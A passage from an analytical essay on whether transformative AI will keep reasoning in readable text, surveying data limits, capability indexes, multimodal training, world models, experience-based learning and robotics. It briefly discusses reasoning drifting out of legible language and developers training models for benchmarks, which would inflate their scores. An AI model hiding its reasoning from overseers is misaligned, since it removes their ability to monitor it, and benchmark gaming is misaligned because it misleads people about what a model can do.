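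Repeating text in training keeps a system just as text-based, but Epoch's forecast already counts repetition, so it can't add much. A shortage of text might have more effect on the choice of architecture. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work in which diffusion models learned substantially more from each unique token than next-token predictors did. A lab with plenty of compute but too little text might therefore switch to diffusion models, which would usually still meet Roger's definition.

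Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text, and messaging apps about as many again. Using all of it would delay running out of text by only a year and a half, violate its writers' privacy, and require rival companies to pool their data. Paying people to write new text is impractical at this scale. The researchers calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

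Models can write far more cheaply than people can. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model can only write from what it has already learned. When researchers trained models on earlier models' output over several generations, the text became more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human writing reduced the problem. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues judged the evidence on training with synthetic data to be mixed, with the clearest successes in areas where a program can check the output. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data.

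Checking helps because it adds information the model did not have. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts. Training on all its attempts would teach it little, but training only on the correct ones would teach it to succeed more often. Models trained on this kind of synthetic text learn less from human writing, but they still learn from words, because the model that writes the text learned its language from people.

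### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning takes this further, because people need to supply only the problems and a way to check the answers. Two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, allow an unusually clean measurement of how much it can add. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 less than a month later. It made R1 from the same pretrained network as V3, mainly through reinforcement learning. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for general ability, Epoch AI gives V3 133 points and R1 140. Before reasoning models, the best systems took about a year to gain seven points.

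Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same effect across the field. On three of four measures, reasoning models brought a sudden jump and then progress two to three times as fast as before. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a format unlike the tasks labs have recently trained on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in speed would be hard to detect.

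The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. Progress may be slower in fields without such checks. That possible slowdown matters less for Roger's threshold than for broader definitions of transformative AI, because much of AI research is programming and its experiments usually produce numerical results.

So far, reinforcement learning has made systems more text-based in Roger's sense, because it taught them to write long chains of reasoning. It could later have the opposite effect, because the efficiency advantage of words over vectors is much smaller outside pretraining. A text shortage would therefore push labs toward training where the case for words is weakest. But labs would not have to give up words, and an AI that learns from its own experiments would get much of its new data as text, such as logs, code and error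 messages.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI finds that most benchmarks stop distinguishing the best models within one to three years, so no single test can show a long trend. The index combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI reports 41 in a June 2026 version, and the data site Globaia reports more than 50 by late 2026.

The statistical method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, which uses it to compare students who took different exams. Each model gets a capability score, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected result on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how steep the curve is. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, the method can place all the models and benchmarks on one scale.

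The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the 50% time horizon that the evaluation group METR measures on software tasks.

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with six points a year for earlier kinds of models. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. Epoch's trend line, fitted to releases up to June, gives 168 for that week, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174, so Fable was about five months ahead. The comparison is approximate because Epoch recalculates all scores when new results come in.

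The record-setting models on the faster trend all reason in writing, which is some evidence that labs can make rapid progress without giving up written reasoning. Epoch notes that reasoning tokens, heavier reinforcement learning and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months of one another, so the trend doesn't show that written reasoning caused the progress.

### From rising scores to transformative AI

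Extending the line gives what Epoch AI calls a "naive forecast". Three more years at 14 points a year would add 42 points. If five points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, the horizon would double more than eight times, growing by a factor of about 340. If systems could do a day's work at the start, their successors three years later could do a project that takes more than a working year. This is the best case for the present path, and it depends on labs finding substitutes for human text, which Villalobos and colleagues think likely.

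However, nobody knows what score corresponds to a 30-fold speed-up of AI research, so the line can't be used to predict when that would happen. In October 2026, Epoch AI answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research.

Critics also doubt that the index measures every ability a researcher needs. Most benchmarks consist of separate tasks, and the model starts each one afresh. A person who joins a lab spends months learning which methods work there and which colleagues' results to trust. Models could improve steadily on short tests while hardly improving at this kind of learning. Developers can also train models for the tests, which would inflate the scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July on EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience. The results suggested that models struggle to do so.

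Newer models weaken this objection. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as a test of how efficiently agents learn unfamiliar interactive environments. Models have also improved at work that is hard to check automatically. On the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 41.3% for Fable, about twice that of the next-best model in the comparison. But learning a new game within one session is much easier than accumulating experience over months, and Fable still fails at most of the freelance projects.

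The disagreement about continual learning bears on whether transformative AI will be text-based. If written notes are a good enough memory for research, labs can continue their present text-based approach. If models must change their weights during a job, a language model could become transformative and still fail Roger's test, because a few dozen updates would exceed the limit. A lab could also retrain its model on the agents' notes between jobs, which Roger's rule permits. This seems the most likely first step, because labs already know how to do it.

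## Experiments with training on images, sound and video

If human text runs short around 2028, labs will want other training data, and the world has far more video than writing. Most leading models already accept pictures as input. A model can learn from pictures and still reason in words, but experiments can test whether training on pictures and sound improves its reasoning, and so whether labs would gain by giving language a smaller role.

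### How pictures enter a language model

A transformer can process anything that software can turn into a sequence of vectors. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, uses pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. The software divides each picture into a 16 × 16 grid of squares and turns each square into one vector. The picture therefore takes up 256 places in the sequence, about as many as 190 words of English. Video can enter as a series of such pictures, and sound as a series of short slices.

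The usual method, late fusion, joins a language model to a separately trained encoder that turns pictures into vectors. A small projection layer converts these vectors into ones the language model can use, and developers then train the combination on pictures with text. The language model keeps its original training, so the pictures are adapted to a system built for text.

Early fusion trains one network on text and pictures from the start. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which a single layer turns squares of each picture into vectors, with no separate encoder. The training loss counts only the text tokens, so the model never has to predict a picture, and a picture affects the weights only through the words that come after it.

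Unified models also learn to produce pictures. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a single network to predict the next token of text and to remove noise from pictures, as a diffusion model does. The network takes 25 denoising steps to make a picture.

The choice between early and late fusion seems to matter less as models grow. Shukor and colleagues at Apple trained 457 models for *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) and found that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.0492 under early fusion and −0.0494 under late fusion. Either way, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, almost exactly the same as for the text-only GPT-3. Early fusion did better in small models, and it trains faster and needs less memory.

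*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* makes a stronger case for training on images early. Models first trained on images late tend to answer from what they know about language instead of using the image, which the researchers call "vision laziness". Apple's measure might not detect this, because a model can predict a caption well by guessing what captions usually say.

### Competition and synergy

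A network that learns two media has to fit both into the same weights. Aghajanyan and colleagues studied how this affects performance in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023). They called it competition when a joint model did worse than two separate models trained on the same number of tokens of each medium, and synergy when it did better.

Their formula for the joint loss has a fixed bonus for synergy and a penalty for competition that shrinks as the model and its training data grow. The two cancel out at a size they called the competition barrier, and beyond it the joint model does better than separate models. They tested this prediction on speech and text, using models of 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters, and the largest joint model did better than the separate speech and text models.

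The formula almost guarantees such a result because a fixed bonus must eventually outweigh a shrinking penalty, so only the trained models count as evidence. Speech is also an easy case because it is already language. The comparison averaged the results for speech and text, so it could not show which had helped the other.

Later work has a different flaw, according to *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026). Researchers often add plain text to a set of captioned pictures, which lowers the share of paired data but also increases the total amount. They then cannot tell which change caused the result.

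### What pictures do for text

The studies from 2026 measure each direction separately. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of other material. The model trained with raw video, sampled at one frame per second, predicted ordinary web text about as well as the text-only model, or very slightly better. Adding captioned pictures made predictions worse, which the researchers attribute to captions reading differently from other prose. On a collection of text less like the training data, every mixture did a little worse than text alone.

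That is little improvement for twice as many training tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, another 520 billion tokens of text would have lowered the loss by about 0.038, or the perplexity by nearly 4%.

An experiment in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* casts doubt on the idea that pictures teach a language model about the world. The researchers trained models on 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion picture tokens, varying only the kind of picture. Compared with training on the text alone, photographs raised text perplexity (lower is better) by 0.075 and video by 0.052. Images of a single solid color lowered it by 0.211, and random noise by 0.183.

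A model can't learn physics from a blue rectangle, so the improvement must come from some effect on training itself. The researchers think that training on one medium always helps somewhat with the other, but that complicated pictures use up capacity the model needs for text. The differences are small compared with the perplexities of similar models in Tong's study, which are about 13 to 16. The researchers used the same random seed throughout, so it is unclear how much of a difference of 0.05 is due to chance.

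Perplexity is not the same as reasoning, and the best evidence that training on images improves reasoning comes from Wu and colleagues. They trained models of six sizes on 250 billion text tokens plus up to 75 billion tokens of image-text data, then gave them 16 text-only tests. The table shows the percentage scores of the largest models, which use 3 billion parameters per token, at the last two points tested.

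| Test | Text only, second-to-last | Text only, final | With images, second-to-last | With images, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialEval (spatial puzzles in words) | 40.3 | 36.0 | 44.3 | 41.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 39.8 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 40.8 |
| MATH | 25.0 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 26.3 |
| MBPP+ (short programming tasks) | 51.6 | 48.7 | 53.4 | 54.2 |
| Average of all 16 tests | 44.4 | 44.8 | 45.9 | 46.0 |

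Wu and colleagues emphasize the gain on spatial puzzles, which was negligible in their smallest models and grew with size. A model that has seen many maps and mazes may well be better at following a described route. But the scores fluctuated widely, and on BBH the model with images led by four points at one test and trailed by four at the next. It averaged about 1.3 points higher, but it also used 30% more training compute, and some of the added tokens were words.

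For AI research, the lack of improvement on mathematics is probably more informative than the gain on mazes. But all these models are tiny by commercial standards, and the benefit for spatial reasoning could keep growing.

### What text does for pictures

The effect of text on visual skills is much clearer. The Meta and Oxford researchers held the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Scores rose on every group of visual tests, most on questions that need outside knowledge and on reading charts and documents. The model also became better at generating pictures, even without a written description to follow.

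Tong and colleagues tested the same thing with questions about images. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of plain text answered them better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of questions. Models trained with video or captioned pictures instead of the text also beat the questions-only model, so some of the benefit came from variety.

A lab that wants a model to understand images well has a strong reason to train it on language too. If it wants to build an AI researcher, it needs to include enough images in training for the model to read plots and screens, but these experiments give it little reason to add many more.

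### Bytes and useful information

Measured in bytes, video is far larger than text. An uncompressed color picture of 224 × 224 pixels takes up about 150,000 bytes, so an hour of video at one picture per second takes up 540 million. Someone who talks for that whole hour says perhaps 9,000 words, or 48,000 bytes of text. Even at this low resolution and frame rate, the video holds more than 10,000 times as much data as the words.

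YouTube has said for years that its users upload more than 500 hours of video a minute. Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate is that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, which is roughly 2,000 trillion bytes. YouTube would receive that many bytes of small frames in about five days. It would take about two years to receive that many tokens, at 256 tokens per frame.

A model would learn very little from most of those bytes. A recorded lecture shows the same room thousands of times, and the exact pattern of the carpet is hard to predict and useless to know. Someone writing about the lecture would leave such details out. If the useful part is the speech, transcribing a full year of uploads would add only about 3 trillion tokens, less than 1% of the web's text, even if someone were talking in every minute of video.

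Tong and colleagues see the selectiveness of text as a weakness, because text is a "lossy compression of reality" that omits physics, geometry and causes. This is a good argument for training on video when the task depends on those things, as steering a robot does, but a weaker one when the task is AI research.

Wu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how far captioned pictures can replace text. A model trained on 30 image-text tokens for every 100 text tokens needed 16.9% more compute in total to match a text-only model's loss. Text used about 90% of the original compute budget and image-text data used another 27%, so the image-text data took nearly three times as much compute as the text it replaced. Even if the whole 10% saving in text compute came from using less text, it would postpone a text shortage by only about six weeks, given that demand grows 2.4-fold a year.

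### Pictures of text

Models might also read text as images instead of as text tokens. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) describes a model that transcribes images of pages. It can recover more than ten times as many text tokens as the vision tokens it uses for the image, because a vision token is a vector, which can hold far more than a word. A model with a limited input length could therefore fit in about ten times as much text by storing old documents as images.

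The method breaks down abruptly when the text is too long. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested one version of the model on longer and longer passages. At 2,500 text tokens, the output was nearly perfect, with one name wrong. At 3,000, the model made up the opening half-sentence, and at 3,500 it made up everything, repeating the phrase "The first time in the past". A memory that fails by making things up would be dangerous in a long research project.

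DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that transcribing compressed pages is not enough to prove the idea. A model would also have to find facts in those pages and reason about them. In the meantime, they recommend their system for producing training data on a large scale by turning pictures back into text.

Even perfect compression would not affect Roger's test much, because an agent that saved its notes as images of pages would still write them in words first, and a person could read them.

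### Solving problems by making pictures

A model that works through a problem in pictures is more likely to fail the test. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind gave visual tasks to Veo 3, a video generator not specially trained for them. The user supplies an image and an instruction, such as a maze and a request to move a dot to the exit. Veo then produces an eight-second video of 192 frames, and any solution appears in the video.

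The system still uses language, because a language model rewrites the user's instruction before the video generator receives it. The researchers say the solutions to some tasks probably come from the language model. They treat the two parts as one black box, so the study does not show how much the video generator can solve by itself.

Unified models combine this kind of problem-solving with writing. At GPT-3's depth, a model that takes 25 denoising steps per picture performs 9,600 serial operations per picture. If each picture builds on the previous ones, the path without words exceeds Roger's limit of 100,000 serial operations at the eleventh picture. Writing pages of explanation between the pictures would not shorten this path, because the model can still read the earlier pictures directly. An AI doing research that thought partly in sketches could therefore fail Roger's test even if it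 produced a long, readable chain of thought. It might still pass the Redwood rule, which accepts pictures.

So far, training models to generate images has not made them much better at answering questions. In the Meta and Oxford experiments, adding up to 200 billion tokens of image-generation data had no clear effect on language or on most visual tests. In a smaller experiment with computer-generated scenes, however, models that had learned to generate a certain color or shape, but had never answered questions about it, later learned to answer such questions faster than models with no earlier exposure to it. The researchers suggest that generating images builds detailed knowledge of shapes and surfaces, which could help with geometry and physical reasoning.

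### What the best models still fail to see

Models that can do research mathematics are still weak at visual tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the image shows a row of coffee mugs, and the task is to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, the task is to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

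The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The questions come in families of four, and a stricter score requires a model to answer all four versions correctly on every attempt. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with those questions than with text and symbols.

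This is probably because written reasoning can't recover details the model never took in. If the vectors for a picture don't record that the third mug has no steam, writing more tokens about the mugs won't supply that fact. More reasoning would help if the model could use it to zoom in and get new vectors, as agents with image tools can.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had failed in May or June 2026, so the test overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Google reports in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that the leading models have improved significantly on the test over six months.

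The gap between models and people is much larger on harder visual tests. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models on visual reasoning that people do by intuition. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, while people scored 93.1%. *HumanSightBench* (2026) used 2,876 questions on skills ranging from reading text in images to following moving objects, and also found that current models are consistently weak at tasks people do easily.

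These failures could push labs toward reasoning in pictures or vectors, because words seem poorly suited to this kind of work. But AI research rarely depends on such work. A model that misreads a curve on a chart can load the chart's underlying data instead. An AI could therefore reach Roger's threshold even if it were mediocre at interpreting images.

### A small share of the data

Text could become a small share of training data. Tong and colleagues found that, as compute grows, more of it should go to data and less to model size for vision than for language. In their ordinary networks, the ratio of visual data to text that a model needs grows as its parameter count to the power 0.57. If a model with 1 billion parameters needed equal amounts, one with a trillion would need 51 times as much visual data as text, and text would make up 2% of its training tokens. For mixture-of-experts networks,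 their exponents imply a slower rise from the same starting point, to about 10 to 1 at a trillion parameters, or 9% text.

A model trained mostly on video could still train on as much text as a text-only model. For example, it could train on 20 trillion tokens of text and 51 times as many tokens of video, or about 1.1 billion hours at one frame per second. In Tong's experiments, adding an equal amount of video did not harm what a model learned from its text. Language also takes up more of the network than its share of the data suggests. Tong and colleagues trained a model with 256 experts without assigning them to text or vision. Far more of the experts came to specialize in text, although training encouraged the model to use them all equally.

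A model trained on a billion hours of video would still pass Roger's test if it reasoned by writing tokens. It would fail if its developers also rewarded it for reasoning in images, and so would a model whose training data was nearly all text.

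## Systems built around prediction, action and reward instead of text

A language model that also learns from video can still do most of its reasoning in words, but some well-known researchers want to build AI in which text isn't central. Most of their designs include a world model, a network that learns to predict how its surroundings will change, often in response to an action. If such a system became the first transformative AI, it would probably fail Roger's test, because it would have little need to put its reasoning into words.

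### Predicting descriptions instead of pixels

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, argues that the method behind language models doesn't carry over to video. A language model can give a probability to every token on a finite list, but video has no such list. Much of what a camera records is also unpredictable. His company, AMI Labs, says in its launch statement that generative models work poorly on sensor data for this reason (reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs*, 2026). AMI wants its models to predict abstract descriptions of the world and ignore unpredictable details.

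LeCun calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The best-known example is Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which learned from more than a million hours of video. During training, the software hides parts of a clip. An encoder turns the visible parts into vectors, and a second network, the predictor, predicts the vectors for the hidden parts. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip to produce the correct vectors. The model can therefore learn that a ball will keep rolling without predicting the position of every blade of grass behind it.

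If a JEPA gave every clip the same vector, its predictions would be perfect but useless. The slowly changing copy prevents this in V-JEPA 2, because training never adjusts the copy directly to make prediction easier. *LeWorldModel* (2026), a smaller JEPA, instead has a term in its training loss that keeps the vectors spread out.

To control a robot arm, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new 24-layer predictor on under 62 hours of robot recordings. It predicts the vectors for the next view from the current view and a possible movement. The robot receives a picture of its goal. It uses the predictor to test 800 random movements, finds those whose predicted results come closest to the goal, and samples new movements around them. After ten rounds it makes one movement, looks again and repeats the search. Planning each movement took 16 seconds. With Cosmos, a world model that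 generates video, it took four minutes even with a tenth as many samples.

The researchers also compared their system with Octo, an open robot model from 2024, on robot arms in two labs that neither model had seen. The table gives average success rates over 20 trials per task.

| Task | V-JEPA 2, % | Octo, % |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
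| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65 | 10 |

These figures are rough, since the robot succeeded more often at placing the box than at just grasping it. In the last two tasks, the researchers also gave it pictures of two intermediate stages. Without them, the robot would have had to search for a plan of about 18 movements. Even with only ten options at each step, there would be 10<sup>18</sup> such plans, and prediction errors grow with every step.

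Later work has made the search easier. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trained one small network to propose sensible actions as well as predict their results. The network reached the goal in 93.5% of attempts across ten simulated tasks, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. On four of the tasks, the researchers also tried goals 100 steps away instead of 25, and success fell to 46.2%, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel. A research project takes many thousands of steps, but the network had only about 17 million parameters, so a larger one might plan further ahead.

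V-JEPA 2 falls far short of the million serial operations that Roger requires for long thoughts. Its 24-layer predictor performs 96 serial operations, so ten rounds of planning for each movement take 960, not counting the encoder. Moving a cup in 18 steps therefore takes about 17,000. If the system planned for long enough to reach a million, it would fail the other condition, because it would pass the limit of 100,000 operations without words at the 105th movement.

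### LeCun's case against language models

The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes an interview in which LeCun said language models were becoming "really good at generating code" but would not lead to human-level intelligence. In his view, they predict likely words without knowing facts, have no lasting memory, and lack the grounding that comes from acting in the world. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports on a talk in which LeCun argued that they are a dead end, partly by comparing them with what a small child can do.

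The remark about code matters a lot for Roger's question because most AI research consists of code and text. LeCun could therefore be right about human-level intelligence even if a text-based system reaches Roger's threshold first. The complaint about likely words applies more to pretraining than to current models, which labs train further on whether their answers are right. The complaint about memory is more serious because it concerns continual learning, and it is unclear how far written notes can solve that problem.

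V-JEPA 2 suggests that JEPAs could become components of language models rather than alternatives to them. Assran and colleagues attached its encoder to a language model, and the combination set records among models of its size on several tests of answering questions about video. In that role, a JEPA replaces the language model's image encoder, and the system still reasons in words.

AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, seems to agree. He told TechCrunch that world models complement language models and do not replace them, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. By August it had produced theory papers but no downloadable model or product. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), preprints from LeCun's circle in late May support the JEPA training target but show that current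 models are brittle. AMI's cofounder Michael Rabbat later told a conference panel that the company was still in a research phase, as Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* reports.

FutureSearch gives AMI a 15% chance of beating the best language models on a recognized benchmark before 2028, and puts most of that chance on tests of physical prediction and video planning. The forecaster admits to believing in language models, which may have lowered the estimate. Even a win on such a test would be only weak evidence that AMI's systems could automate AI research.

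### Worlds to practice in

Other researchers use world models to train agents. In Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, the agent first plays a game and records what happens. A world model learns from the recordings to predict the next situation and the reward. The agent then practices on imagined games inside the model, so it needs to play far fewer real ones. The 2023 version learned to mine diamonds in the video game Minecraft without watching any human play, though its designers helped by rewarding it for each of 12 steps toward a diamond, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe.

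Newer systems, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and the startup Odyssey's Odyssey-3, turn a written description into a scene that a user can explore in real time. Inc. Russia reports that Odyssey has shown a controller, built on its model, that learned the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* from about two hours of recordings and then played *Red Dead Redemption 2* without further training. The company also says that a few dozen hours of demonstrations were enough to control robot arms, which recovered from failed grasps even though the demonstrations contained none.

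The case for training agents in simulated worlds is that reading can't replace practice. Eric Xing, whose institute in Abu Dhabi released the world model PAN 2 in November 2026, compares learning from text to learning to swim from theory, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). But an agent can learn bad habits in a simulated world. If the model wrongly lets a robot's fingers pass through a cup, the robot may learn a grasp that works only in the simulation.

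Agents in these systems could still think in words. PAN 2 takes written actions as input, and the agent in one of Odyssey's demonstrations received its task in ordinary language. A lab could put a language model in a simulated world and let it write out its plans.

Generated worlds are also less useful for AI research than for robotics. A coding agent doesn't need a learned imitation of a computer, because it can run its program on a real one and get an exact result. A learned simulator might help predict the results of training runs that are too expensive to try, but labs already predict some of these results with scaling laws.

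### What AlphaZero had that most jobs lack

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best evidence that AI can become superhuman without human text. It started with the rules of chess, shogi or Go and no human games. For each position, its network estimated who would win and assigned a probability to each move. A search procedure used these outputs to look ahead and choose a better move than the network alone would have. After each game AlphaZero played against itself, training adjusted the network to better match the search's choices and the game's result. The improved network then made the search stronger. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after about four hours of training on thousands of Google's chips.

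Chess suits this method unusually well. The rules provide an exact simulator and determine who has won. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the task gets harder at the right pace. Even two players who move at random will finish a game, so the program has something to learn from at the start.

An agent that types at random gets no such start. If a programming task needs only 20 correct tokens in a row, each from a list of 100,000, random typing would succeed once in 10<sup>100</sup> attempts, so the agent would never receive a reward. Pretraining on human text avoids this problem because the model's first attempts are sometimes right. Most open-ended work also lacks an automatic score. Nobody can write down the rules for a good research direction, and it may take months to find out whether one was good.

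DeepMind's later MuZero learned its own model of a game, so its search no longer needed the rules. MuZero still needed a score and a huge number of games.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, want to extend AlphaZero's approach far more broadly. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data can teach a machine many things people already know but can't take it much beyond them. They want agents to learn over months or years from the results of their own actions. The rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as error rates or energy use, rather than from people's judgment of an answer.

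Silver and Sutton also think it very unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, and they expect agents to find more efficient ones. Their essay therefore challenges Roger's hypothesis more directly than LeCun's case does. AI research gives an agent plenty of measurable results to learn from, since every training run ends with a loss and a set of test scores.

Sutton is harsher about language models in recent interviews. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says they are about a quarter of intelligence. Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake", arguing that the world is far more complex than any simulator and that an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton also objects that generative AI can imitate but can't evaluate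 its own output, so it can't make real discoveries.

That last objection no longer fits the evidence. Language models now do research mathematics, where a proof checker can verify their results, and the training that made them good at it is a form of learning from experience. Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more, a thousand times as many. AlphaProof still worked in text. It combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning method and wrote its proofs in a formal language that mathematicians can read.

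So the two researchers could be right about where future training data will come from and wrong about the medium in which AI will think. Their argument does, however, give a reason why AI reasoning might drift away from text. If human writing makes up a tiny share of what an agent learns from, and rewards depend only on results, there is less and less to keep its reasoning in ordinary language. Developers could resist this drift, but they would give up some performance if wordless reasoning works better.

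An agent that starts without any human text, as AlphaZero did, seems much less likely to become an AI researcher. It would have to discover programming for itself, or learn to read so that it could use labs' existing software and papers. In a talk that NUS News covered, Sutton called language models a "momentary fixation" but acknowledged the more basic problem that most existing reinforcement learning algorithms still can't learn continually.

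Both researchers have founded companies to close that gap. Silver's, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It announced a round of hiring in September and had apparently published no results by late 2026. Sutton and Javed launched Oak Lab in July. They eventually aim to build a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines Sutton's plan for such an agent, in which every component learns continually and each weight has its own learning rate. By Roger's rule, an agent like this would fail within a few dozen updates during a single task, whatever language it thought in.

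Silver also helped build Google's Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, so these doubts are informed by experience with language models. Many researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic disagree and think language models can achieve a great deal, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

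### Language inside robots

Many robot controllers were developed from language models, even though one would expect words to matter least in robotics. Developers further train a language model that can read images on recordings of robots at work. The resulting vision-language-action model takes an instruction and a camera image and outputs a movement.

Language gives such a robot knowledge that its recordings lack. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, could pick up a toy dinosaur when someone asked for the extinct animal, because the underlying model's training data included text about dinosaurs. Some later models also write a short plan before the robot moves. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, for example, first writes the next step of a chore and then computes the motion.

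Robot models produce movements in two main ways. RT-2 divides each direction of movement into 256 levels and writes the level as a token, so it produces movements the same way it produces text. Other models, including π0.5, have a separate module that starts from random numbers and refines them into a smooth motion. Under Roger's wording, a robot using RT-2's method could write nothing but movement codes for an hour and still technically satisfy the text bottleneck. This loophole exists because 256 movement codes make up only about a quarter of a percent of a list of 100,000 tokens, so most of the list is still words.

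In its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* announcement of November 2026, Google DeepMind describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The series began as a vision-language-action version of Gemini, so this counts as a success for robots that contain a language model. If the rate applies to each part, a robot that handled 500 parts in a shift would fail about 20 times.

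General-purpose language models can also control robots directly. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is remarkable for a general-purpose model, but it would be a poor success rate for a kitchen robot, and a simulation leaves out much of what makes real hands difficult to control.

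V-JEPA 2 outperformed Octo, a vision-language-action model, but both received their goals as pictures, so the comparison is little evidence for or against the value of language. Better evidence for designs not built on text is that some recent controllers, such as DreamZero, start from a video generator instead of a language model. LeWAM, which uses neither, also performed competitively with established methods on physical robots. Video may well be the better foundation for fast, precise movement. Even then, a robot needs to know what people want it to do, and Assran and colleagues suggest that language would often be a more natural way to tell it than a picture.

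### Does transformative AI need a body?

By Roger's measure, transformative AI probably would not need robots. The measure compares AI with labs where people do all the mental work, and technicians can install the servers and repair the cooling in both cases. The speed of the required progress also limits what robots could contribute. The AI must match 300 days of progress in 10 days, but a modern chip spends two or three months in the factory. Most of the speed-up would therefore have to come from better algorithms and better use of the chips that labs already own.

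LeCun's and Xing's objections to text apply fully under Karnofsky's wage test, which a language model that only writes would not meet. A language model might still do the planning, though. It could decide in words which shelf to stock next while a small, fast controller moves the robot's arm. Several robot makers already divide the work this way.

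## Evidence from how people learn and think

LeCun bases his case against language models partly on how people and animals learn, but Roger thinks human reasoning may work somewhat like a chain of thought, as a series of separate thoughts. Brain research can test part of both arguments by showing whether people need language to reason.

### Reasoning without the language network

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) argues that people use language mainly to share their thoughts and don't need it to think. Much of its evidence concerns the language network, a set of connected areas in the brain's left hemisphere. Researchers find this network by comparing brain scans taken while people read or hear sentences with scans taken during a similar task without language, such as reading made-up words. The network responds to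 speech, writing and sign language, and to both grammar and the meanings of words. If people thought in words, the network should be active when they reason.

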